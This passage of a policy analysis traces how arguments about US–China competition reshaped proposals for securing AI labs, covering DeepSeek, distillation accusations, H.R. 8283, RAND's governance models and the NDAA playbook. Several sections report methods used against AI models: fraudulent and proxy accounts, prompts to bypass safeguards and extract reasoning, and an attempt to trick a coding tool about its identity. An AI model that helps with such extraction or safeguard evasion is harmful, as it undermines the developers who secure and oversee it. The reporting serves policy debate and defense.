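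The dates also count against the simplest version of the lobbying explanation. Altman argued publicly for an American-led coalition against authoritarian AI in July 2024, and Amodei asked senators to protect America's lead in July 2023, both while a Democrat was president. In 2023, as Abiri notes, the technology industry's main trade group also told senators that heavy regulation would give authoritarian countries an advantage. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, warned in a June 2023 speech that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead and set the rules for AI. Companies could therefore offer Trump an argument that both parties already accepted.

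### Abiri's case that the race serves deregulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, makes the fullest argument that the race story persists because it is useful. He says the story rests on what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety oversight now because the speed it gains will bring lasting security later. In his account, companies like this belief because it frees them from accountability, and politicians like it because it is simple. Once people equate leadership in AI with national survival, leniency starts to look like the only patriotic choice.

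Abiri says the belief depends on three assumptions and disputes each of them:

- **The lead will last.** He answers that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.
- **Rules slow companies down a great deal.** He answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can draw investment, and points to environmental standards, which pushed carmakers towards electric vehicles.
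- **Going faster without safeguards makes the country safer.** He answers that it gives adversaries tools for disinformation, puts the means of making biological weapons in more hands, and encourages countries to deploy systems that no one can control.

Much of his evidence for the political side comes from the March letters, and it fits OpenAI best. As he describes, the company argued that state laws and copyright limits would help China, and it offered voluntary cooperation in exchange for relief. He also quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" without European-style regulation.

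His reading of Anthropic is weaker. He interprets the company's call to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment" as a plea for regulatory relief. In the letter, the sentence continues "at the federal agencies" and concerns how the government buys and uses AI. He does not discuss Anthropic's suggestion that the law might have to require safety tests, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to escape rules. He also says the framing of Amodei's 2023 testimony encourages acceleration, although Amodei asked senators for strict, mandatory security standards and said that the right rules might slow AI development substantially.

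Abiri writes that national security concerns lie at the heart of the race framing alongside commercial interests. He finds a similar pattern in Beijing, where officials dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance when they issued their July 2023 rules, but kept security assessments and content controls. He warns that the evidence about China's motives is more circumstantial. But if Chinese officials loosened rules partly for fear of falling behind, lobbying by American companies cannot be the only reason a race leads to deregulation.

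The argument needs adjusting before it applies to lab security, because a security requirement is a kind of regulation. The race with China can be a reason for or against such rules, depending on whether Chinese labs catch up mainly through theft or through their own work. Abiri's figure for the shrinking gap doesn't settle this, because it doesn't show how much of the catching up came from copying. A company that stresses espionage but wants its security obligations to be voluntary is taking inconsistent positions.

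Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, distrust the catastrophe argument as much as the race argument. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI companies and AI safety groups have used both a supposed arms race and speculative "existential" risks to take over decisions about how much danger is acceptable. They think engineers should measure risks and democratic institutions should decide which ones to accept, as they did with nuclear power even during the Cold War. Their examples are mostly about military use of AI, where the race helps to justify deploying unreliable systems, and do not show that the labs exaggerated the danger of theft.

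Both papers criticise the national-security frame but argue within it. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that lower safety standards may put the US military at a disadvantage against China. Abiri says he accepts the Regulation Sacrifice "on its own terms" and tries to show that it fails to provide security. These academics have no products to sell, so their choice to argue this way suggests that by 2025 people felt they had to talk about security to be heard in Washington, whatever their goals.

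### The reply: belief and real spies

One reply to Abiri is that companies talked about China because they were worried about it, and they had some reason to be. Linwei Ding had stolen AI secrets from Google, though a judge later threw out his espionage convictions. Security reviews and Anthropic's reports also suggest that a capable state could get into the leading labs. It would have been careless for executives who knew this not to tell the White House.

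Sincerity and self-interest are hard to separate because people readily believe arguments that help them. The most informative requests are therefore those that would burden the company making them. Anthropic's request for possible mandatory testing would have bound Anthropic. Its suggestion that agencies buy only from companies with better security would have bound it too, though that might also have shut out smaller competitors that could not afford such security. Its request for tighter chip controls would have hurt Chinese rivals and placed little burden on Anthropic. OpenAI's requests about labs in America would mostly have helped OpenAI. OpenAI's fear of China may still be sincere, but outsiders can't easily tell from its letter.

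There is therefore good evidence that the companies and advocates adapted their language to the new administration, but weak evidence that they changed their beliefs. They took up the administration's language within weeks, and some used it to ask for things they wanted anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose earlier views are best documented, had linked AI to rivalry between nations before Trump won, and they gave that argument more prominence afterward.

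### Britain renamed its institute too

Britain offers a partial test of whether the American change of government was necessary for the argument to shift. On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A Conservative government had founded the institute in 2023, and Labour kept its name for seven months after taking office in July 2024, so the renaming did not coincide with a change of government in Britain.

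Kyle said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In Britain, "security" mostly meant stopping criminals and terrorists from misusing AI. British officials did not ask the institute to track a race with China, a job Lutnick gave its American counterpart four months later.

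The comparison is flawed because Britain was not insulated from Washington. Kyle made his announcement three days after Vance's speech in Paris, and Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's declaration. British ministers may have been accommodating Trump, or they may have concluded independently that voters and allies cared more about security than safety. Either way, a government could drop the word "safety" and still fear mass harm, so renaming the institute is poor evidence that its officials had adopted the competition argument.

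## What did DeepSeek and the copying of American models change?

On January 20, 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which worked through a problem at length before answering. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, only four months after OpenAI had shown the first version of o1. OpenAI charged for access and hid most of its model's reasoning, whereas DeepSeek let anyone download R1's weights and read its reasoning in full.

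A week later, on January 27, alarmed investors sold shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. It lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any American company had suffered. Much of the alarm came from DeepSeek's statement that training had cost about $5.6 million. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), this convinced investors that a company could build a frontier model for "the price of a house in London". The figure came from DeepSeek's report on V3, the model that the company developed into R1. It covered only V3's final training run, not earlier experiments or the further training that produced R1.

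R1 made the American lead look shorter. In 2024 Aschenbrenner had expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their methods secret. After R1, people estimated the lead in months. IAPS put it at 7 to 10 months in 2025. In April 2026 Andrew Lohn told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that Chinese models had tended to be about half a year behind (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*).

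When the American lead is six months, a theft that saves a rival six months erases it. The case for securing the labs therefore depended heavily on how DeepSeek had caught up, since better security would do little against engineers who had succeeded through their own skill.

Within days, OpenAI told the Financial Times it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of it. Neither OpenAI nor Sacks published any evidence. When Nature published a paper on R1 that September, DeepSeek's researchers denied having copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages in their training data would have included text written by AI.

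In April 2025 the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled American models. The committee relied heavily on OpenAI, which had told it that DeepSeek's staff had bypassed safeguards to extract the models' reasoning. OpenAI had a stake in the finding, but it also held the records of who had used its models.

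Advocates of the competition argument could now point to DeepSeek, a named company with a product that people could compare with OpenAI's. Until then they had relied mostly on unnamed insiders and on Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who had stolen files but had not produced a rival model. But nobody had accused DeepSeek of breaking into a lab.

### What the labs reported

In February 2026 OpenAI sent the same House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of using OpenAI's models to train a competitor. The company said accounts linked to DeepSeek's employees had reached its models through outside services that hid where the requests came from. Google also reported copying that month. One of its cases involved 100,000 queries, according to *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026).

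Anthropic made the most detailed accusation. It accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of making over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests, and information from other companies, but the public could not check any of these claims.

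DeepSeek made a little over 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges in these campaigns, or less than 1%, according to a post on longform.social. That could still have been useful, since Anthropic's threshold for a successful attack starts at about 10,000 transcripts. A single transcript may contain many exchanges, however.

The next accusation was against a much larger company, the Chinese technology and e-commerce group Alibaba. In a letter described in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), Anthropic accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities through 28.8 million exchanges on almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, or about 640,000 exchanges a day. Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company and said distillation could speed up China's progress towards the abilities of Mythos Preview.

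In October Anthropic reported further attempts and changed its product. Users could no longer edit a conversation's history in ways that helped them extract the model's reasoning, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

### Washington takes up the complaint

The White House adopted the labs' account on April 23, 2026, in a memorandum known as NSTM-4. In it, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the heads of federal agencies that mostly Chinese actors were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* quotes him as saying they used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and prompts meant to get round a model's rules.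 Kratsios said the government had information showing this but did not publish it.

He promised to share information with AI companies about who was copying their models and how, to help the companies work together, to develop best practices with them, and to explore ways of holding the copiers to account, though this last promise committed the government to no specific action. A day later the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), an article by a member of the Law Reform Institute. Uren doubted that the plan would have Chinese labs "shaking in their boots". Zhou reports that by mid-October the government had not put any of them on the Entity List for distillation. American companies generally need a licence to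 supply foreign organisations on that list.

In July Kratsios made a more specific accusation, that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build its new model, Kimi K3, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Members of Congress wanted penalties. On April 15 two Republican representatives, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, introduced H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). As introduced, the bill would work in four steps:

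1. Within 180 days, the State Department determines which foreign entities have carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models or supplied fraudulent accounts for them.
2. The department publishes the names of the attackers on a public list.
3. A committee of agencies votes on whether to add entities caught after that first assessment, and companies they own, to the Entity List.
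4. The president may block the property of any identified entity in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with it.

The Commerce Department would also collect confidential reports from the labs and publish advice on defending models. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that this would take five staff and $35 million by 2031, and that the penalties would affect very few additional people and companies.

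The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. In mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it, partly to buy time to develop American models safely. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

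Two other bills address related problems. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) describes an October proposal for the standards agency NIST to develop guidance on resisting distillation. One of its sponsors argued that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. Moolenaar's bill would change espionage law so that courts treat any company based in a foreign adversary country as an arm of that country's government, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bill would toughen penalties for trade secret theft* (2026). He introduced it in July, a few weeks before a judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions.

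The most detailed official accusation came on September 8, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They wrote that the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and routed requests through "transfer stations", grey-market services that hide a user's location. They also wrote that MiniMax had tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

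An advisory has no legal force. The agencies recommended that American companies:

- watch for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately run at maximum usage
- subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, so that the copies turn out worse
- compare their findings with those of other labs and cloud providers.

### How much did the copying help?

The agencies concluded that distillation was the "critical core" of the six companies' work. Helen Toner had reached a different conclusion in April, in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Lohn also works, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She found strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they kept up.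 She warned against policies that assume Chinese progress comes only from theft, because Chinese researchers are "genuinely innovative".

Both sides argued partly from the scale of the campaigns. The agencies took it as proof that distillation was central, and Toner took it as a sign that the companies gained at least some benefit. Her inference is safer, because a company may collect a great deal of data that adds little. Billions of tokens are also a small share of the trillions of words used to train a frontier model, although a little well-chosen data late in training can improve a model disproportionately. The agencies may have better evidence that they have not published. Toner had urged the FBI and the intelligence agencies to find out whether Chinese companies were coordinating their copying and whether their government was helping.

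The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of the twelve had not been released when R1 appeared in January 2025. Claude 3.7 came out that February, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September, after the stated period. DeepSeek released updated versions of R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant those. But of the models listed, only some in OpenAI's GPT-4 family could have helped to train the original R1, which frightened investors.

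The list of 18 models that Moonshot supposedly copied also includes one whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. It appears to count a Google image model twice, once by its official name and once by its nickname, Nano Banana. The labs' own reports still support the main accusation, but these slips suggest that the lists are not a precise account of what each company took.

The agencies were more careful about Beijing's role. They alleged "awareness, not direction", as The Next Web put it, and said only that awareness was likely. That falls short of the fourth step of the competition argument, that the Chinese state is willing and able to steal from labs.

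The third step, that theft would let Chinese developers skip the work that keeps them behind, has more support. Toner explained that copied outputs can speed up or replace some stages of training, especially making training data. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports H.R. 8283, says that distillation therefore gets around the export controls on chips. Anthropic had made much the same argument about stolen weights in March 2025. The argument applies less well to distillation, because the copier still needs chips to train its own model.

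A lab that copies a model also has to wait until it can query that model. On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). If he is right, distillation can shrink the American lead but cannot reverse it. Chinese labs could still overtake American ones through their own research, which is one reason Toner did not want policymakers to underrate that research.

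### Why stronger locks would not stop it

Public statements often described distillation as if it were a break-in. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) said foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks. WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms* described the bill as aimed at companies and governments that copy "model weights and architectures". The bill itself lists weights among the things that extraction attacks acquire.

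In distillation, the copier sends questions to a model, as any customer does, and keeps the answers, without taking the model's weights. Researchers showed in 2024 that carefully chosen queries could recover the last layer of some commercial models, but that layer is a small part of the weights. Toner told the senators that stealing a whole model requires the file that holds its weights.

RAND's security measures would therefore have done almost nothing against the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. Requiring several people to approve access to the weights would not have helped, because the copiers never tried to reach them. Limits on outgoing data are meant to catch a huge file leaving the lab's network, but the copiers used only the answers that the lab sells. DeepSeek's success is poor evidence that labs had been broken into, and even if a lab reached SL5, a customer could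 still copy its model's abilities by collecting answers over time.

Even defences that work against copying have drawbacks. Toner noted that strict monitoring will flag some legitimate users and make the product harder to sell. Lohn mentioned that a leak of Anthropic's code had revealed a routine for poisoning models trained to copy its product. The agencies similarly advised altering answers, and The Next Web objected that some innocent customers would get worse answers without knowing it.

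Thefts that involved getting inside a company are better evidence for securing labs, and Toner listed three. In 2023 an intruder reached OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI believed the intruder was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. Ding took files about chips from Google. In April 2026, two weeks before Toner testified, hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. The cases show real weaknesses, but Toner did not attribute the OpenAI and Mercor thefts to China.

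Distillation and theft may still be connected, because stopping distillation could encourage theft. Lohn observed that China could not try out Mythos, which Anthropic offered only to selected users, and so would have to steal it to learn what it could do. The labs are also more tempting targets because they hold long lists of unfixed software flaws that their models have discovered. Anthropic had predicted a similar effect in its August risk report. On this reasoning, a campaign against distillation makes strong security against theft more necessary, even though that security does nothing to stop distillation.

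The two Georgetown researchers wanted action on more than copying. Toner warned Congress against measures that focus on distillation alone, because they could divert resources from stopping cyberattacks. She wanted the Justice Department to make clear that labs can share information about attacks without breaking competition law. She also wanted the law to let labs vet and monitor staff closely, but asked for "a scalpel" and not a "sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures". She said companies must not use trade secret protection as an excuse to hide risks from the government and the public.

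Lohn doubted that H.R. 8283 had "the teeth to fully live up to its title". He proposed mandatory federal cybersecurity standards for large AI developers, using size thresholds like those in California's SB 53, which include annual revenue of at least $500 million. If Congress would not act, he thought CISA might be able to issue binding directives, as the Transportation Security Administration had done for pipelines and railways. He also suggested that Congress demand assurances that the labs can protect what they build before taxpayers help them with energy, finance and relief from regulation to keep America ahead of China.

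### National security or company property?

The American labs that complained of copying were accused of it too. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* noted that artists, authors and media companies are suing the labs for training on their work without permission. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the government to defend such training as fair use. In February 2026 it complained to Congress that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs without permission. The cases differ, because DeepSeek's alleged copying broke terms that OpenAI's users accept and involved hiding who was sending the requests. But breaking those terms is ordinarily a private dispute between a company and its customer.

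*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a report from Taiwan, describes objections to H.R. 8283 from experts it does not name. They argued that terms of service are an unstable basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. They wanted Congress to limit the law to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to protect open-source development and safety research. They also feared that the government would rely on the labs' own disclosures, and asked for a public summary of the evidence behind each accusation.

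The bill as introduced gives these critics good grounds. It treats querying a model to train another as an attack if doing so breaks the model's terms, even if the user deceived no one. It names China and Russia as countries of concern, but it also covers any foreign entity that carries out such an attack. A Paris start-up that trained on Claude's answers against Anthropic's terms could end up on the list, while an American start-up that did the same could not. A law meant only to protect the lead over China would not need to cover French companies. The sponsors were open about their mixed purpose, citing national security in their findings alongside companies' "intellectual property rights and economic competitiveness".

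Supporters of the bill reply that companies cannot protect themselves through the courts. Lohn said it was uncertain whether distillation breaks American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage. In a Just Security article, supporters argue that blocking accounts doesn't deter Chinese labs, which gain a lot from copying and lose little when caught, and that only the government can impose serious consequences. The article also argues that the harm goes beyond the companies, because Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" could give the armed forces copied abilities without the safeguards. The risk is plausible, though the public accusations describe commercial models and not a military system built from copied outputs.

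The article's answer on evidence is stronger. It concedes that the debate had so far rested on disclosures by the targeted labs, and that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular Chinese lab. A mandatory government assessment could fill only part of that gap, because the bill lets officials put findings in a classified annex and forbids them to publish a lab's confidential information without its permission.

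Industry groups objected to the burden the bill would impose. Cloud providers would have to check whether their customers had links to listed companies, and American firms that had built products on Chinese models could face hard legal questions. Just Security treats these concerns as a reason for careful licences and transition periods. The objections complicate the charge that the bill simply serves industry, because it would help labs that sell access to closed models but could burden firms that host or build on models made by others.

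### Beijing's answer

China rejected the accusations. The day after the September advisory, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to "technological self-reliance", according to ABC News. She also called for more cooperation on AI, which was expected to come up in talks between Trump and Xi Jinping later that month. A Chinese embassy spokesman in Washington called the allegations an attack on China's development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, The Next Web reported.

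Neither statement dealt with the details, such as the fraudulent accounts. Lohn gave a reason to doubt that Beijing is determined to get American models. China blocks American AI services itself, and the commerce secretary had told the Senate that China had not bought any of the advanced American chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy. In Lohn's view, American labs want the most capable system whatever it costs, while Chinese companies want theirs to be cheap, good enough and used everywhere. Distillation suits the Chinese aim well because it saves money and produces a decent model, though not one that matches the best.

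China has also started to worry about theft of its own AI technology. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to discuss restricting access to the country's most advanced models. They also discussed using China's national security law against people who steal or leak Chinese AI technology. In April, Chinese regulators had stopped the American company Meta from buying the AI start-up Manus for $2 billion.

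The plans were still under discussion, and the public learned of them from anonymous sources. If the report is right, Chinese officials were looking for ways to protect Alibaba's best models around the time Anthropic accused Alibaba of copying Claude. The report and the accusation could both be true, because a model trained partly on answers from another company's model may still contain plenty of original work that its owner wants to protect.

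## What did the new reason change in the measures proposed?

The competition argument changed what people wanted labs to guard and what they wanted the government to do about theft, but it changed the technical advice much less. In both 2023 and 2026, advisers told labs to limit access to their weights, watch for insider threats and exchange warnings with the government. By 2026, proposals also covered know-how and the answers models give customers, and Congress and the White House had moved from asking labs to account for their security to offering them help against spies.

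The new reason can't explain all of these changes. Trump's officials wanted fewer rules for AI in general and would probably have dropped Biden's reporting rule regardless of the argument about Chinese spies. Someone who accepts the competition argument can also still want to regulate the labs, as Mahmood did.

| | 2023 and early 2024 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What to guard | Mainly weights | Weights, insights and outputs |
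| Duty on the company | Voluntary promises, a federal reporting rule, and proposals for binding standards and licences | Mostly voluntary cooperation, with some proposals for binding standards |
| Government's role | Mainly regulator | Mainly source of intelligence and punisher of foreign thieves |
| Staff | Narrow access, joint approval and insider-threat programmes | The same, plus background checks with government help |

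### Watching servers, staff and customers

Whom a lab has to watch depends on whether it is protecting weights, insights or outputs. Weights are files on servers, so a lab can concentrate on hackers and the few employees who can read the files. Insights are also in people's heads, so the lab has to control what its researchers know and whom they tell. The lab sends outputs to customers deliberately, so it has to watch those customers if it wants to stop others copying its model.

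The White House promises of 2023 and RAND's 2024 report dealt with model weights. Aschenbrenner gave priority to algorithmic insights in June 2024, and Biden's memorandum that October covered training techniques as well as weights. In 2026 the White House memorandum on distillation and H.R. 8283 dealt mainly with model outputs.

The competition argument explains these additions well, because insights and outputs are more useful to a rival lab than to a terrorist. A rival gains even from a somewhat worse copy if making it saves time and money. But Anthropic's 2023 policy had already covered insights and outputs, so the later proposals partly spread one lab's existing practice.

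### From regulating labs to punishing thieves

By the middle of 2025 Trump's officials had abandoned Biden's reporting rule and the security standards in his export rule. The main federal proposals of 2026 put pressure on thieves instead of labs.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes two such proposals. Section 810, like the bill Moolenaar introduced in July, would have courts treat any company based in an adversary country, such as China or Russia, as an arm of that country's government. Prosecutors in a case like Linwei Ding's could then point to the company he had founded in China instead of having to prove that he meant to help the Chinese state. Section 811 would make it a crime to send trade secrets abroad without permission or to incite someone to steal them.

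In November 2026 a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), signed by the chairmen, put some of its recommendations under the heading "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". Most of the report concerned Americans' use of Chinese models, which the chairmen compared to the spread of cheap Huawei equipment through American telephone networks.

Punishment suits the argument about competing with China better than the argument about preventing catastrophe. A Chinese company that wants American chips or customers could lose access to them if Washington blacklists it, but a terrorist group with a stolen model has no such business to lose, and no penalty would get the model back.

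### Whom to trust inside the lab

Anthropic's main recommendation in 2023 was two-party control, which treats every employee as a possible thief. Later proposals called for vetting, which aims to identify untrustworthy people and keep them out. Aschenbrenner wanted security clearances and regular integrity tests, and the Harrises wanted strict vetting. By 2025 even RAND's mildest option for governing the labs included access to the government's programmes for vetting staff.

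Someone who fears a particular foreign government has more reason to look into employees' backgrounds, and may start to treat nationality as a warning sign. A clause in the House intelligence bill for fiscal 2027, for example, would bar intelligence money from the National Laboratories, which are government research centres, unless they refused entry to people from countries such as China, Russia and Iran (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). The clause does not apply to AI companies.

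A background check at hiring might have found nothing on Ding, because he began taking Google's files three years after he joined. Two-party control might not have stopped him either, because he copied material he could already read.

The Senate committee wanted faster security clearances for leading AI companies and researchers. Its stated aim was to let officials share secrets about foreign threats with them, though an engineer with a clearance may also be more trustworthy.

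### What stayed the same

Sharing information about threats appears among the measures at every stage. Anthropic proposed it in July 2023, Biden's officials promised it in October 2024, and the three companies that wrote to Trump in March 2025 all asked for it. In June 2026 Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee that officials should strengthen the existing channels rather than build new ones. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) also asked for clear guidance on what companies can share without breaking competition law or export controls. His organisation has a policy against lobbying, and he declined to recommend specific legislation.

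The proposals also kept conditions on government purchases, basic controls on access, and tests for dangerous abilities. Under section 704 of the Senate's intelligence bill, the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center would provide a facility where outside researchers could test models before release.

These measures lasted partly because they work the same way whoever the thief is. A limit on data leaving a server stops theft by criminals as well as by spies. Officials and companies could therefore keep the measures while changing the reason for them.

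### RAND's advice on matching rules to reasons

In October 2025 Mitch and colleagues explicitly linked security measures to the reasons for adopting them. They based their four governance models on how the United States enforces security in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They wanted policymakers to consider how dangerous AI was, their own reasons for acting, and whether companies already had enough reason to protect themselves.

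Their chapter on rationales gives three reasons for binding labs to security standards, and each leads to a different model:

- **Preventing catastrophe.** Theft or misuse of an advanced model could cause serious harm, and most of the cost would fall on the public. This reason leads to standards that the government enforces.
- **Protecting the government's own use of AI.** A model that a foreign agent had corrupted might mislead officials who were running a military operation or analysing secrets. This leads to security conditions for companies that supply federal agencies.
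- **Preventing a race to the bottom.** A company may spend too little on security if it expects its competitors to do the same. This leads to shared standards that the industry runs itself.

Competition with China is not among the three. The researchers offered a fourth model, voluntary cooperation with the government, for policymakers who thought market incentives were mostly enough.

Government-enforced standards would need a new law. A developer would register its model and assess its own security, and a regulator would assign the model a risk tier based on the computing power used to train it. The developer would then submit a security plan. Officials would inspect its sites, try to break into its systems and protect employees who reported problems. Penalties would escalate, up to an order to suspend operations.

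Under the federal-supplier model, companies could choose whether to take part, but only those that met the standards could sell to agencies. The standards would be stricter for more sensitive government data, and an independent assessor would check compliance. A lab that didn't want federal business could ignore the standards. Mitch and colleagues also noted a gap in the existing arrangements, under which agencies already use OpenAI and Anthropic models through approved cloud services. A company can supply models this way without applying the full set of controls to the computers on which it develops them.

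In the industry-run model, a consortium would write the standards, arrange outside audits and publish a list of certified companies. It could remove a company from the list but could not force companies to join. Under voluntary cooperation, officials would share intelligence, help write guidance, test labs' defences and help check their staff, but there would be no common standard to enforce.

The researchers rated the four models against one another:

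| Model | Security achieved | Likelihood that companies comply | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Heavy |
| Conditions for federal suppliers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-run certification | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | None |

These ratings are judgements based on other industries and interviews, since nobody has run such a scheme for AI labs. They still show a difficulty for people mainly worried about China. Mitch and colleagues thought government-enforced standards had the best chance of keeping out state hackers but would also take the labs the most time and money.

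Congress and the Trump administration chose something close to voluntary cooperation, the option RAND's researchers rated weakest on security. One argument for this choice is that the NSA knows things about foreign hackers that no company can find out for itself, and a lab might gain more from that knowledge than from inspections. Mitch and colleagues also warned that overly burdensome rules can lead companies to comply only on paper. But a lab that wants to save money can turn down voluntary help.

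### How a playbook became guidance

The main attempt to legislate on lab security in 2025 shows how a measure can change on its way through Congress. On June 11 four members of the House, two from each party, introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025). Under the bill the NSA would write an "AI Security Playbook" on defending advanced AI from theft. The director would have to:

1. look for weak points in AI data centres and among developers
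2. identify which models, insights or other information would help a thief to develop advanced AI
3. work out how to detect, prevent and respond to attacks
4. say which levels of security, if any, would need substantial government involvement
5. describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a secure government facility, with staff vetting, security clearances and protection against spies.

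The NSA would have to interview experts, visit the sites where companies develop AI and work with a federally funded research centre that had studied how to protect models from states. RAND fits that description. The director would report to the intelligence committees after 90 and 270 days. The sponsors wrote that the fourth task gave the government no power to regulate anyone.

One of the sponsors, John Moolenaar, argued for the bill on competition grounds, saying "the U.S. must win the AI race", according to MeriTalk. But the bill names no country. It covers AI whose theft would pose "a grave national security threat", and its examples are systems that match human experts in fields such as biological and chemical weapons, hacking, persuasion and improving themselves. These examples are close to the fears behind Biden's reporting rule. The sponsors meant to stop states and any other thieves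 with large resources, which could include a rich criminal gang.

The second task reflects the competition argument, because it concerns what would speed up a rival's work. Moolenaar's public case for the bill was about the race, but the bill also used a definition based on danger. Its definition of theft included "exploitation of public interfaces", which could cover distillation.

House members put the playbook into their annual intelligence bill, H.R. 5167 (2025), as section 411. In the Senate, Todd Young and Mark Kelly sponsored a companion, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, which called for "guidance" rather than a playbook. MeriTalk reports that under their bill the NSA would recommend ways to deal with insider threats, including staff vetting. Young said the bill would help "preserve America's technology advantages".

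A shorter version became law on December 18, 2025, as section 6601 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Its full text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025).

| | House bill, June 2025 | Law, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What to protect | AI whose theft would be a grave threat, with examples | AI technologies in general |
| Possible thief | States and other highly resourced actors | "Nation-state adversaries" |
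| Threat | Theft | Theft and sabotage |
| Staff vetting | Part of the hypothetical government project | Not mentioned |
| Working with companies | The NSA must consult leading developers | The NSA may collaborate with them, voluntarily |
| Deadline | Final report after 270 days | None |

The law contains no statement of purpose, but its wording leans towards competition. Congress told the NSA to identify what would help adversary states make "progress" in advanced AI or let them tamper with American systems. The law omits the earlier list of dangerous abilities and the earlier references to thieves who do not work for a state. It names no country, and someone worried that a hostile state would build weapons with a stolen model could still support it.

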